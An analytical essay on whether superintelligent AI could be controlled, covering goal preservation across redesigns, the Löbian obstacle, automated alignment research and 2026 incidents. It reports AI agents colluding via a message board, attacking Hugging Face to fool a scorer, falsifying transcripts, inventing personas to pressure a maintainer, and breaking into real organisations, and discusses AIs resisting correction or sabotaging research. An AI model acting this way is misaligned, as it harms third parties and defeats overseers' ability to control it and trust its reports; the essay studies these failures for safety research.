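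He also offers a proof that explicit control is impossible, because a system ordered to "Disobey!" violates the order whatever it does. But this shows only that no agent, whether a machine, a soldier or a dog, can obey every conceivable order. Control in the sense of being able to direct, correct or stop a system does not require it to obey contradictory orders, and an off switch could still stop a machine that failed this test.

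The trade-off between safety and control is more serious, because it would remain even with perfect engineering. If people can always overrule a system, they can overrule it when it is right, and some of them will have bad intentions. Yampolskiy concludes that a system either obeys malicious people or is beyond everyone's control. But a system could take orders from some people and not others, just as a bank lets only certain employees open its vault. Somebody would still have to choose and oversee those people. That is an old political problem, and it does not prove that control is impossible.

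Yampolskiy also collects limits from other fields. The cyberneticist Ross Ashby, for example, showed that a regulator that responds only to errors can never be perfect. A thermostat turns the heating on only after the room has become too cold, yet it still keeps the room comfortable. In a passage Yampolskiy quotes, Ashby compares such limits to the law of conservation of energy, which rules out perpetual motion and has been very valuable to engineers.

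In a later interview, Yampolskiy compared permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. *Why They Disagree* (2025) lists the premises of this argument. One is that guaranteeing permanent safety would mean writing the most complex software ever and keeping it free of bugs for a hundred years or more. Another is that a system that modifies itself could store parts of its code outside itself, and guarantees about the rest would not cover those parts.

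Yampolskiy would be right about the long run if the risk of catastrophe never fell. At 1% a year, the chance of getting through a century is only 37%. But lasting safety does not require zero risk. If the annual risk started at 1% and halved every decade, the chance of never having a catastrophe would be about 82%, however long the future lasted. Whether people could reduce the risk that steadily is an open question, and an 18% chance of catastrophe would still be serious. The comparison with perpetual motion still fails, because a perpetual motion machine has no chance of working.

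Yampolskiy quotes several of his opponents. Yudkowsky objects that anyone who calls friendly AI theoretically impossible is making a claim about every possible mind, including human minds, some of which are friendly. When he calls the problem impossible, he means he can't see any way to solve it. He has also said that with 200 years to work on it, and no penalty for failing, he would feel very relaxed about humanity's chances. So even one of the best-known pessimists thinks the obstacle is a lack of time and room for error. Christiano argues that well-defined algorithmic problems usually turn out to be either solvable within ten years or provably impossible, and that early failures are little evidence of which kind a problem is. He thinks a proof that alignment is impossible could even be useful, because it would give everyone a reason not to build such systems.

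Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter think that it may be nearly impossible to control a much more intelligent system that is trying to escape, but that its designers have the advantage of choosing its goals. Their reply accepts much of the third premise, but it depends on the fourth being false and on the system keeping those goals as it redesigns itself.

### Predicting the winner

Being unable to predict what a superior mind will do does not prove that nobody can control it, although it is often taken as proof. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, for example, argues from the theorems of Turing and the logician Kurt Gödel that any sufficiently expressive AI will behave unpredictably. But even if individual actions are unpredictable, the result may not be. If an amateur plays chess against a program rated 800 Elo points higher, the odds are about a hundred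 to one that the program will win. The amateur can't predict all of the program's moves, because then he could play just as well himself, but he can be confident that he will lose.

Both sides can use this example. Pessimists can argue that a superior system would probably win a conflict with people, even though they cannot explain how. This answers critics who demand a detailed account of the escape from Vinge's house. Optimists can argue that people who know a system's goals can predict the outcome without following its reasoning, so a system with the right goals could be safe even if people could not understand it.

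Skill matters less when the starting position is one-sided. The best chess program in the world, left with only a king, will lose to a competent amateur who has a king and queen. Containment is meant to give people that kind of advantage over an AI from the start. It may fail because the real world, unlike chess, has no complete list of legal moves, and the AI may find one that people did not know about.

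### When people no longer understand

How much understanding matters depends on what runaway self-improvement would produce. In October 2026, Conitzer took part in a working group on the conditions under which developers should start recursive self-improvement. The suggestions ranged from fixing security holes to ensuring that the resulting AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. He thinks they varied so widely because the participants had different outcomes in mind, and he distinguishes three levels.

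At the first level, AI is a much stronger version of what exists today. It breaks into computers and proves theorems far more easily, but it affects the physical world only through existing connections. At the second, it acts in the world directly and may run factories of robots, build more factories and send out probes, while still reasoning in terms that people can follow. At the third, it thinks in concepts that people don't have, and they see the world changing without understanding what is happening.

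Better computer security and barriers would help most at the first level. At the second, people would face a much more powerful system but could still understand its plans well enough to object. At the third, they might lose the ability to direct it even if it wanted their guidance. Conitzer compares this to asking a dog whether the family should move to Japan or to Turkey. The dog can show whether it wants dinner or a walk first, but that doesn't help the family choose a country, and even after the move the dog will hardly understand what has happened. People might still be able to stop such a system, but they would have little idea what they were stopping or what would follow.

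Some people doubt that the third level is possible because they believe that human intelligence is universal and can eventually understand anything. Conitzer is less sure. He suggests that quantum physics may already be at the limit of what people can grasp intuitively, even though they can predict the results of experiments. Likewise, an alien with poor intuition about ordinary mechanics might predict every mechanical experiment correctly but never think of the wheel. Conitzer does not know whether anyone has thought much about which level a successful runaway would reach, or what that would depend on.

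## Would an AI's goals survive repeated redesign?

The fourth premise of the uncontrollability argument is that nobody can reliably set a system's goals and keep them intact in its successors. If that premise is false, weak barriers matter much less. A superior system that shared people's goals would have no reason to escape, and it could help people contain systems they trusted less.

The premise requires that the first system in the chain have the right goals and that each later system get them from the one before. Mathematicians use the same two steps to prove that a statement is true of all the whole numbers. They show that it is true of the first number, and that whenever it is true of one number, it is true of the next. A developer who managed both steps would have aligned every system in the chain, including those too clever for people to examine.

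The first step can go wrong because developers reward the wrong thing. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) describes game-playing systems that lost points whenever they were "killed". The systems learned complicated attacks that crashed the game just before they would have lost.

A system can also learn the wrong goal from the right reward, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. In one experiment, developers rewarded a system for opening locked chests, each of which used up a key. Chests always outnumbered keys during training, so the system needed every key to earn the most reward. The developers then put it in an environment with twice as many keys as chests, and it still collected all the keys before it opened the last chest. Nobody could have told from its behaviour during training whether its goal was to open chests or collect keys.

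### Goals that protect themselves

A capable system might keep its goals without anyone's help. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that almost any system that pursues a goal will try to protect that goal. Bostrom later called this "goal-content integrity".

Suppose a system's only goal is to eradicate malaria, and its developer proposes to change the goal to eradicating tuberculosis. The system judges the proposal by its current goal. After the change, it would stop working on malaria and more people would get malaria, so it has a reason to refuse. The goal doesn't have to be a good one for this reasoning to apply. A system whose only goal was to make paper clips would have the same reason to refuse a change to eradicating malaria.

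Goal preservation therefore helps only if the developers got the goals right. If the goals are slightly wrong, the system has a reason to resist correction or hide the fault. Greater intelligence won't necessarily fix them. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, another online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, points out that an AI system that wants to change itself may not want to change in ways people would like. A serial killer doesn't necessarily become kinder by becoming more intelligent and disciplined.

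The argument also doesn't show that goals would persist across a whole line of systems. If a system accidentally builds a successor with slightly different goals, the successor will protect its own goals, not its predecessor's. Salib notes that it would not want to revert. Each accidental change is then permanent unless someone else undoes it.

All this assumes a system that plans ahead and understands how changes to itself would affect its plans. A system without these abilities might let anyone redesign it. And a system that wants to pass on its goals may not know how.

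### Can a reasoner vouch for its successor?

A proof would be the most secure way to show that an AI's goals would survive redesign. Researchers say that an agent "tiles" if it keeps producing agents that share its important properties, like a pattern repeated across a floor. For example, a system, A, that acts only when it can prove from a fixed set of axioms that the action is safe might build a smarter successor, B, that follows the same rule and uses the same axioms. In a purely logical setting, according to LessWrong's *Tiling Agents*, A can trust B if it can formally prove that B's conclusions will be true.

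Suppose an AI, A, designs a successor, B. A can't check B's actions one by one beforehand, because B will think of actions that A never would. Instead, A has to prove that whatever B proves to be safe really is safe. But B uses A's axioms, so A would have to prove that its own axioms never lead to a false conclusion.

A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 rules this out. It applies to any consistent set of axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. If the axioms prove "if S is provable, then S is true" for some statement S, they also prove S. If A could prove this conditional for every statement, it could therefore prove every statement, including that 0 equals 1 and that a disastrous plan is safe. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called the resulting difficulty the Löbian obstacle in 2013. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*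 (2013) adds that a machine has the same difficulty when it rewrites its own code, since it can't confirm that even its reasoning before the change was sound.

A can still approve a successor, B, that uses weaker axioms if A's axioms include the statement that B's are sound. But B's own successor then needs still weaker axioms, so each generation can prove less than the one before. This makes the scheme a poor basis for an intelligence explosion.

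There are partial solutions. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff constructed two infinite sequences of agents in which each agent can justify activating the next and every agent has at least a chosen level of proving power. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can reason about their own reasoning, and offers two logics that avoid this inconsistency.

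Another approach is to give up certainty. The obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, because such an agent can consider its successor's conclusions very probably true without asserting that they always are. Stuart Armstrong pointed this out in 2013, but he did not show that such agents would keep their properties. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches basic results of that kind for agents that choose whatever has the best expected outcome.

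*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) objects that AI has succeeded by moving away from logic and towards statistical learning, and that a proof about the outside world is no more reliable than a statistical calculation because it starts from assumed probabilities. Developers of self-modifying programs have since moved away from proof too. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) describes the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites its code only after proving that the change is beneficial. Practical systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine instead accept changes that do well in tests.

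The Löbian obstacle therefore rules out a kind of guarantee that today's developers don't try to give. It doesn't show that successors will go wrong, since people can't prove their own reasoning is sound either and still train competent apprentices.

However, a system can pass every test and still get worse. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) studies an automated gate that accepts or rejects each proposed update after a limited test. It constructs a chain of updates in which every step raises the test score, which the gate measures correctly, but lowers the true score. For example, if the test lasted an hour, each version might do better than the last during that hour and worse afterwards. The paper shows that this can happen, but not how often it would. A longer test would catch this chain, but another chain could get worse only after the longer test ended.

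### Ninety-nine per cent, a hundred times

Without proofs, some risk remains at every redesign, and the risks add up. Suppose each new system has a 99% chance of getting its predecessor's goals intact, the generations are independent, and nobody repairs a failure. Then the goals have about a 37% chance of surviving a hundred generations, just as a 1% annual risk of catastrophe leaves a 37% chance of getting through a century. Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, makes the same calculation for an alignment technique that is 99.9% accurate. The figure falls to about 95% after 50 generations and roughly 60% after 500. (Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic.)

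The chance that an AI's goals survive also depends on the number of generations. In Chalmers's example, 49 improvements of 10% each make a system more than a hundred times as intelligent as the first. If each improvement had a 99% chance of preserving the goals, they would survive all 49 with a probability of 61%. If each system were instead twice as intelligent as the last, it would take only seven generations to pass the same hundredfold mark, and the probability would be 93%. But larger steps are probably harder to get right, so an explosion with fewer generations is not necessarily safer.

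Checks can improve the odds a great deal. Suppose developers test each system before using it, catch 90% of the failures, and rebuild those systems. About one generation in a thousand then goes wrong unnoticed. A second test that also catches 90% would reduce this to about one in ten thousand, but only if it doesn't miss the same failures as the first.

| Assumptions, with a 1% chance of failure in each generation | Chance that the goals survive 100 generations |
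|---|---|
| Independent failures, no checks | 37% |
| Independent failures, one check that catches 90% | About 90% |
| Independent failures, two independent checks that each catch 90% | About 99% |
| Independent failures, two checks that miss the same failures | About 90% |
| One shared flaw that affects every generation or none, no checks | 99% |

As the last row shows, correlated failures can also help. If developers use the same method throughout, and there is a 99% chance that it works for every generation, they take a 1% risk once rather than a hundred times. But if the method is flawed, no generation will have the right goals, and there may be no system with the right goals to detect the problem. It is also optimistic to assume that a method will work for every generation if it works for the first, because it may work on weak systems and fail on strong ones.

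Goals could also shift gradually. If each redesign moves them one unit in a random direction, many of the shifts cancel out, and after a hundred redesigns the goals will typically be about ten units from where they started. If every shift goes the same way, they will be a hundred units away. Training that rewards systems for pleasing their reviewers might push goals in the same direction every time. Zhang and colleagues discuss a known example of changes accumulating, model collapse, in which models trained on the output of earlier models gradually lose variety. Model collapse harms the models' quality, but it is not evidence about their goals.

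Repair changes the calculation even more than checking does. Suppose each redesign has a 1% chance of damaging sound goals, and damaged goals have a 20% chance of being restored in each later generation. The chance that the goals were intact would level off at about 95%, however many generations followed. But a system with damaged goals has a reason to resist repair, so the work would fall to people or to an older system they still trusted, and both would probably be weaker than the damaged one.

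Nobody has measured how faithfully goals pass through a real series of AI systems, so the 99% is only an illustration. The arithmetic still shows that the number of generations matters less than whether anyone can find and correct the errors.

### AI systems as alignment researchers

During an intelligence explosion, people could hardly do all this checking and repairing by themselves. Many developers hope that AI systems will do much of it, and Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, test whether they can. (Two of the three have ties to Anthropic, which makes the models they used as researchers.)

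The researchers chose ten failures that existing tests can measure, including deception, flattery, power seeking and giving in to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small model for about 30 minutes and saw its score before trying again. The agents could not copy the behaviour of a stronger model, and a method did not count if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

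For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The methods selected for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues excluded the 2.4% of attempts in which they caught an agent cheating.

They also asked 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety to propose methods. The researchers contributed 30 ideas for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea in all seven cases, and the agents needed 6.4 hours on average to get that far. But the researchers never saw any results and could not revise their ideas, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so luck partly explains it. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison. Agents that started from a human idea did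 no better than agents that chose their own direction.

A smaller experiment comes closer to the problem of passing on goals. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. So a weaker system can help align a stronger one. But the two models were only two points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where tripling software efficiency is worth about seven. The early version had also already received some alignment training, and its final score came from the same audit on which Sonnet had been trying to raise its score.

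In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute consider what would happen if developers repeated such a step many times. Agent 0 would provide evidence that Agent 1 is safe, Agent 1 would do the same for Agent 2, and so on up to superintelligence. The paper argues that this could end in disaster even if no agent tried to sabotage the research, because the agents could honestly produce a convincing safety assessment that is wrong.

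The assessment requires judgements that nobody can check directly. Since a safe test can't give a system a real chance to do great harm, developers must decide how much the system's answers in tests reveal about its conduct elsewhere. They must also combine many pieces of evidence. Suppose ten studies all indicate that the next system is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If the studies are independent, the chance that all ten are misleading is about one in ten million. If they all depend on one assumption that has a 20% chance of being false, that chance is 20%. Agents with the same training are likely to share assumptions.

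Bowkis and colleagues expect AI systems' errors to be harder to find than human errors. Training rewards research that reviewers approve of, so the errors that remain will tend to be those that reviewers miss. Some will also be unfamiliar. For example, an agent might reveal to a system that it is being tested by naming a file "scheming_test.py", a mistake a human researcher would be unlikely to make.

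Other sciences recover from shared errors. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through an invisible medium called the aether, but physicists abandoned the idea after Michelson and Morley's experiments and Einstein's theory of special relativity. In alignment, researchers might discover a shared error only after releasing a dangerous system. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that agents must learn to make these judgements well the first time. One approach is to train them on similar tasks that people can check, and another is to divide a hard judgement into easier ones. No one has yet shown that either approach works for this purpose.

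The two papers are compatible. Chen and colleagues chose failures that a test can detect, and they warn that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. Their results show that AI systems can find remedies for a fault once somebody has described it and built a way to measure it, while Bowkis and colleagues worry mainly about faults nobody has noticed. The pessimistic argument is strongest for systems that could cause a catastrophe on release. Until systems are that dangerous, developers can compare each safety assessment with how the system later behaved to learn how often such assessments are wrong.

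Conitzer makes the more basic objection that fully automated alignment research is a contradiction in terms, because creating the automated researcher would be the last piece of alignment work that people do. If they take no part after that, everything that follows depends on whether the initial system is aligned with humanity. He allows one possible exception, a system that consults faithful simulations of human beings, but nobody can build those. An approximate simulation would depend on a learned model of people, which is the sort of thing developers would already be trying to align.

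His objection applies to a complete handover. It doesn't rule out having AI systems do most of the research while people can still reject the results. Even after a handover, the first system's goals might not need to be perfect if it reliably looked for its own mistakes and corrected them. But people would have to get that disposition right without further help. Conitzer thinks some automated alignment work would be better than none if a runaway began anyway, though he calls relying on it a "Hail Mary", a desperate last attempt.

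### Would an AI refuse to build its successor?

An AI system that considered building a better one would face the same problem as its makers, because the new system might not share its goals. Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues that it might therefore choose not to build one. His reasoning applies to any system that acts as if it had goals, whether or not it has a mind.

In his example, people train a system to make paper clips, but it comes to value bending metal into the shape of a clip. It could train a more capable successor with the same reward. The successor might discover that casting clips is more efficient than bending them, and come to value casting. The developers would see this as an improvement, but the first system would have created a powerful rival for the world's metal. The first system also couldn't simply copy its real goal into the successor, because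 that goal is spread across billions of learned numbers that it may be no better at reading than people are.

The outcome depends on the order in which AI systems acquire three abilities: recognising this danger, improving themselves and aligning a successor. A system that can align its successors before it can improve itself has no reason to stop, but one that recognises the danger and can't yet align a successor has a reason to wait. Salib thinks the second case is much more likely, because most people can understand the danger, only a few can improve the most advanced AI, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicted in 2024 that progress would level off for a time once AI reached roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way".

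AI systems that want to preserve their goals may not be able to avoid being redesigned. Developers now direct AI systems to work on their successors. At Anthropic, for example, Claude carries out a rising share of research. A developer whose system refused could retrain it or use another, so the systems that took part in self-improvement would tend to be those that cared least about preserving their goals. Salib suggests that AI systems might cooperate to stop human research, for instance by corrupting data or adding bugs to code. Such sabotage could prevent an intelligence explosion, but it would also mean that people had little control over AI.

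A system might also find ways to improve that are less likely to change its goals, such as running on faster chips or making exact copies of itself, neither of which requires new training. Salib replies that if a system wants to be the one bending metal, a copy would be a competitor, and that running much faster might change a system's values. The objection to copying works only if the goal refers to the system itself. If a system wanted as much bent metal as possible, whoever bent it, copies could help.

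Salib uses the fourth premise against the first, arguing that the difficulty of passing on goals gives an AI system a reason to stop improving itself. But that reason applies whether the system's goals are good or bad. It would disappear in both cases if AI systems learned to align their successors reliably, and a method that could preserve good goals through a hundred generations could preserve bad ones for just as long.

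## What has the behaviour of AI systems shown so far?

Developers already try to contain their AI systems and give them the right goals, so how those systems behave is evidence about the third and fourth premises of the uncontrollability argument. By May 2026 METR had documented 44 incidents in which AI agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Some agents broke out of test environments, some made up results and some tried to hide what they had done. The best-documented cases came to light that summer, mostly in tests of how well AI systems can hack.

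### The attack on Hugging Face

In early July OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that asks an agent to break into software through a particular weakness and bring back a hidden code, the "flag". OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, without access to the internet. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated what the agents did in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. (Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.) They found that the agents that tried to cheat usually had tasks that were unintentionally impossible. On the evening of 8 July one of these agents set up a message board, and within a few hours more than 50 were using it. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

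The agents quickly worked out how to get the flags without solving the tasks. But they had concluded from a paper about the benchmark that the automated scorer would reject flags not earned in the intended way, so many of them began trying to fool it. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, mostly to find out how the scorer worked. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they ran programs on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. None of this could have raised their scores, because OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how a flag had been earned.

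Some agents cooperated by ending their runs early to collect information for the others, even though they risked failing their own tasks. Others refused to take part, and OpenAI quotes one that called the attack "clearly unethical", but the refusals did not stop the attack. Another agent stopped because its instructions did not cover attacking a real company, then carried on after a different agent, which had no authority to give permission, posted "GO". One internal research model accounted for most of the activity, so the same training probably produced both agents that refused and agents that attacked.

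The agents also deliberately falsified entries in around 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that the investigators examined. The tests were small and easy to notice. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, adds that the agents were trying to fool the scorer and only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. But a person checking those transcripts would have read the same false entries.

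### How long it took to notice

OpenAI had earlier warnings. An agent wrote the first unauthorised note to other agents on 12 May, during a training run. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access. On 4 July, the agents' activity caused an internal service to fail. The staff who dealt with the failure did not yet know what the agents' communication meant. They repaired the service, which happened to wipe the message board, and restarted the tests. A new board appeared on 8 July because the repair had not changed the agents' behaviour.

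Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. An alert went off at OpenAI on 19 July, eight days after the attack began. That day, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, and staff began to shut down the test runs. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI learned that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.

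OpenAI could therefore stop the agents once it knew what they were doing, but it took more than a week to find out. People who doubt the second premise expect small failures to teach developers how to prevent large ones. In this case, the small failures came about six weeks before the large one, and the staff who saw them did not pass the lesson on to the people who needed it.

OpenAI argues that its usual safeguards would have made a great difference. It had not applied them to this test because it wanted to measure what the models could do. It calculates that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. It also reports that the instructions and software surrounding the model in ChatGPT reduce its tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym by more than a hundredfold. Both findings are self-reported. The first may also be too favourable,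 because OpenAI had improved its monitoring using what it learned from this incident.

The outside investigation can't settle these points. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and looked almost entirely at events between 7 and 13 July. OpenAI set the scope and could remove non-public information from their report, though they write that, except where they note it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They had so much material that they left a large part of the analysis to AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable". They took no payment apart from free credits for running AI models. Their work supports the account of what the agents did that week, but the claims about the missed warnings and how well the safeguards would have worked are OpenAI's own.

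### 122 runs at the AI Security Institute

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. It gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse to measure the most the models could do. In its *Incident Report*, AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests* points out that it is harder to accuse AISI of exaggerating the dangers, as some people have accused AI companies of doing with their own products.

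| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious sequence, which lasted 34.5 hours, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to pressure the project's real maintainer. When someone questioned the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual traffic on 28 July, about three days after the unsanctioned behaviour began, and staff ended all the runs within an hour.

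About a fifth of the Mythos 5 runs included an unsanctioned action, but the nine cases were not independent. One agent took most of the actions in a sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. AISI had also made the challenge harder by mistake, and in a number of runs its instructions led the agent to conclude that no solution existed within the rules. This can't fully explain the behaviour, because in some runs agents took unsanctioned actions even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly. AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because it hadn't been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction.

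The internet connection in AISI's test environment was intentional, so no agent broke out. The episode is therefore evidence about how the agents behave when they have an opportunity, but little evidence about whether a barrier would have held. AISI adds that the agents nearly fooled people in several cases, and that those people's alertness stopped the agents where no technical barrier would reliably have done so.

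### Cases that came to light months later

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Claude gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations in six of these runs, the earliest in April. Anthropic managed to contact two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

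In August, while gathering material for METR, Anthropic found a batch of transcripts that this review had missed. According to SecurityWeek, a scan of that batch turned up a fourth case, from January. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* says that almost no other developer could have carried out the whole search. It adds that a duty to report incidents begins only when a company knows about them.

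In all four cases Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. Because of a misconfiguration in a contractor's test environment, this was false. The three models in the first group of cases then reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest, broke into the same company's systems in four runs. In each run it eventually recognised that the company was real, and in none did it stop for that reason.
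- Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing a malicious program on the real internet would be wrong, and then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. It took the year 2026 on the systems' clocks as proof. The program ran on 15 real computers.
- An internal research model, the newest of the three, concluded that its target was real and stopped, though later than Anthropic would have liked.

Anthropic warns against concluding much from three isolated cases in different tests, although their order suggests improvement. After a second assessment in September, it named two faults in the models' conduct. The first is recklessness, a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm. The second is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence to justify what it is doing.

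### How reassuring are the numbers?

Most test runs showed none of this. In AISI's challenge, 112 of the 122 runs included no unsanctioned action. Anthropic's first review found about one break-in per 23,500 runs. At OpenAI, 1,200 agents out of tens of thousands used the message board, probably no more than about 6%.

These figures can't be combined into a general rate of misconduct. Anthropic counted only break-ins at real organisations, while AISI counted any action outside the limits of its test. The OpenAI agents that never found the message board didn't see the invitation to join the attack, so they can't be said to have refused it. Most of the 500 or so agents that used the board but stayed out of the attack were not active on it at the time.

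An average rate can also hide differences between situations. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An agent that can do its task honestly has little reason to cheat, so a low average rate is weak evidence about how agents behave when they get stuck. Even a very low rate produces many incidents if developers run enough agents. At one break-in per 23,500 runs, a million runs would lead to about 43 break-ins.

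OpenAI responded by isolating the model responsible for most of the attack and pausing part of its training. In September it shelved the planned October release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. OpenAI found this fault before the public could use the model. But the fault was still there a month after OpenAI had described new training meant to keep its models within their tasks and permissions. Withholding a release also does not reduce risks inside the company, where the July attack began.

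Anthropic rated misalignment risk "low" in its September 2026 system card, the document in which a developer reports its tests of a new model. Anthropic has also signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of its incidents. It says the agreement gives METR wide access, including to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to staff who may share confidential information. An outside investigation on those terms would be better evidence than a company's rating of its own product.

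### Rehearsals for a takeover?

Christiano offered the most alarming interpretation in three public lectures in November 2026. He helped invent a standard method of training AI systems on human feedback and sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation, but he was speaking for himself. According to the published summary of the lectures, he thinks the Hugging Face attack followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would. The two main differences were that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely.

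The similarities are real, since agents that should have been separate worked together, and some collected access and information that were of no direct use for their own tasks. They broke into another company's systems and then their developer's, and they falsified records. Christiano attributes such conduct to training that produces systems which pursue high scores. He argues that if developers penalise cheating, a system may learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. OpenAI's findings partly support him. Complex cheating and unauthorised communication both became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the model behind the attack, and training reinforced the cheating. This makes it harder to attribute the attack solely to one badly designed test.

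But the two missing elements are most of what would make an attack a takeover. The 700 agents were trying to pass a test and, as far as anyone can tell, had no further aim. Christiano thinks the risk of a takeover within three years is high, but his view needs a reason why systems that aim for high scores would come to seek power over people. Omohundro's argument that systems will protect their goals suggests one, since people can end a run or correct a score. No agent in these incidents is known to have acted on that reasoning.

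On a sceptical interpretation, people set up the tests badly and the systems did as they were told. The developers and AISI asked for hacking, removed safeguards and, in some cases, set tasks the agents could not solve or gave them false information about their surroundings. Anthropic describes its own incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that surrounds a model and connects it to its tools). The Next Web concludes that the places where developers take models "off the leash" are less controlled than anyone assumed. Even at Hugging Face, which was attacked, Adrien Carreira, who worked on the company's technical account of the attack, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was exploring what it could do. If this is right, the remedies are fairly ordinary: isolating tests properly,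 watching them as they run and telling agents what is out of bounds.

The sceptical interpretation fits Anthropic's incidents better than it fits the other incidents. OpenAI's agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks. In AISI's test, nobody had instructed any agent to deceive people. Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that it had reached a real company, although in two of the four runs it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. OpenAI itself blames poor alignment as much as poor security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. People will also keep making mistakes. If an agent is safe only when its task is possible, its instructions are complete and its connections are closed, its developer is relying on containment to make up for unreliable goals.

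The two interpretations can both be right about the incidents so far, because a careless test can provide the opportunity while training determines how the agent uses it. They differ mainly about later systems, and the incidents can't settle that difference because no system so far is an ultraintelligent machine in Good's sense. Better test environments might contain every present model and still fail against a system that finds weaknesses faster than people can repair them. But agents that cheat together to pass a test may never pursue larger goals, however capable they become.

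The record also includes only incidents that somebody found. A maintainer saw through the false identities, and the falsified entries investigators found were easy to recognise. Anthropic's January case stayed unknown for about seven months, although there was no sign that the model had tried to hide it. If a more capable system successfully concealed its actions, its transcripts would look like those of a system that had behaved well.

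## Would rivals hold back, and what could slow or steer the process?

The fifth premise of the uncontrollability argument is that rivals will not hold back. If this is true, good barriers and alignment methods may not help much, because somebody will go ahead without them. Whether rivals hold back depends on the incentives that companies and states face, and their conduct in 2026 gives a first indication of how they respond.

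### When does it pay to start?

People often describe the race as a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by going ahead whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither did. Conitzer, a game theorist, heard this description at the October 2026 event where his working group met, but some there rejected it. He built a small model to find out when the description is right.

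Two players, which can be companies or countries, each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. Starting is worth 1 to the player who does it and nothing to the other. Each process also causes an expected damage of r, measured relative to the benefit of starting, which both players suffer equally. This r is unrelated to returns to research effort. An r of 3/2 could be a 15% chance of a loss ten times as large as the benefit.

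The table shows what you would get in each case. If neither player starts, both get 0.

| Expected damage (r) | Does the damage add up? | Both start | Only you start | Only the other starts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | Yes | 1/2 | 3/4 | −1/4 | Both start and are better off |
| 3/4 | Yes | −1/2 | 1/4 | −3/4 | Both start and are worse off (Prisoner's Dilemma) |
| 3/2 | Yes | −2 | −1/2 | −3/2 | Neither starts |
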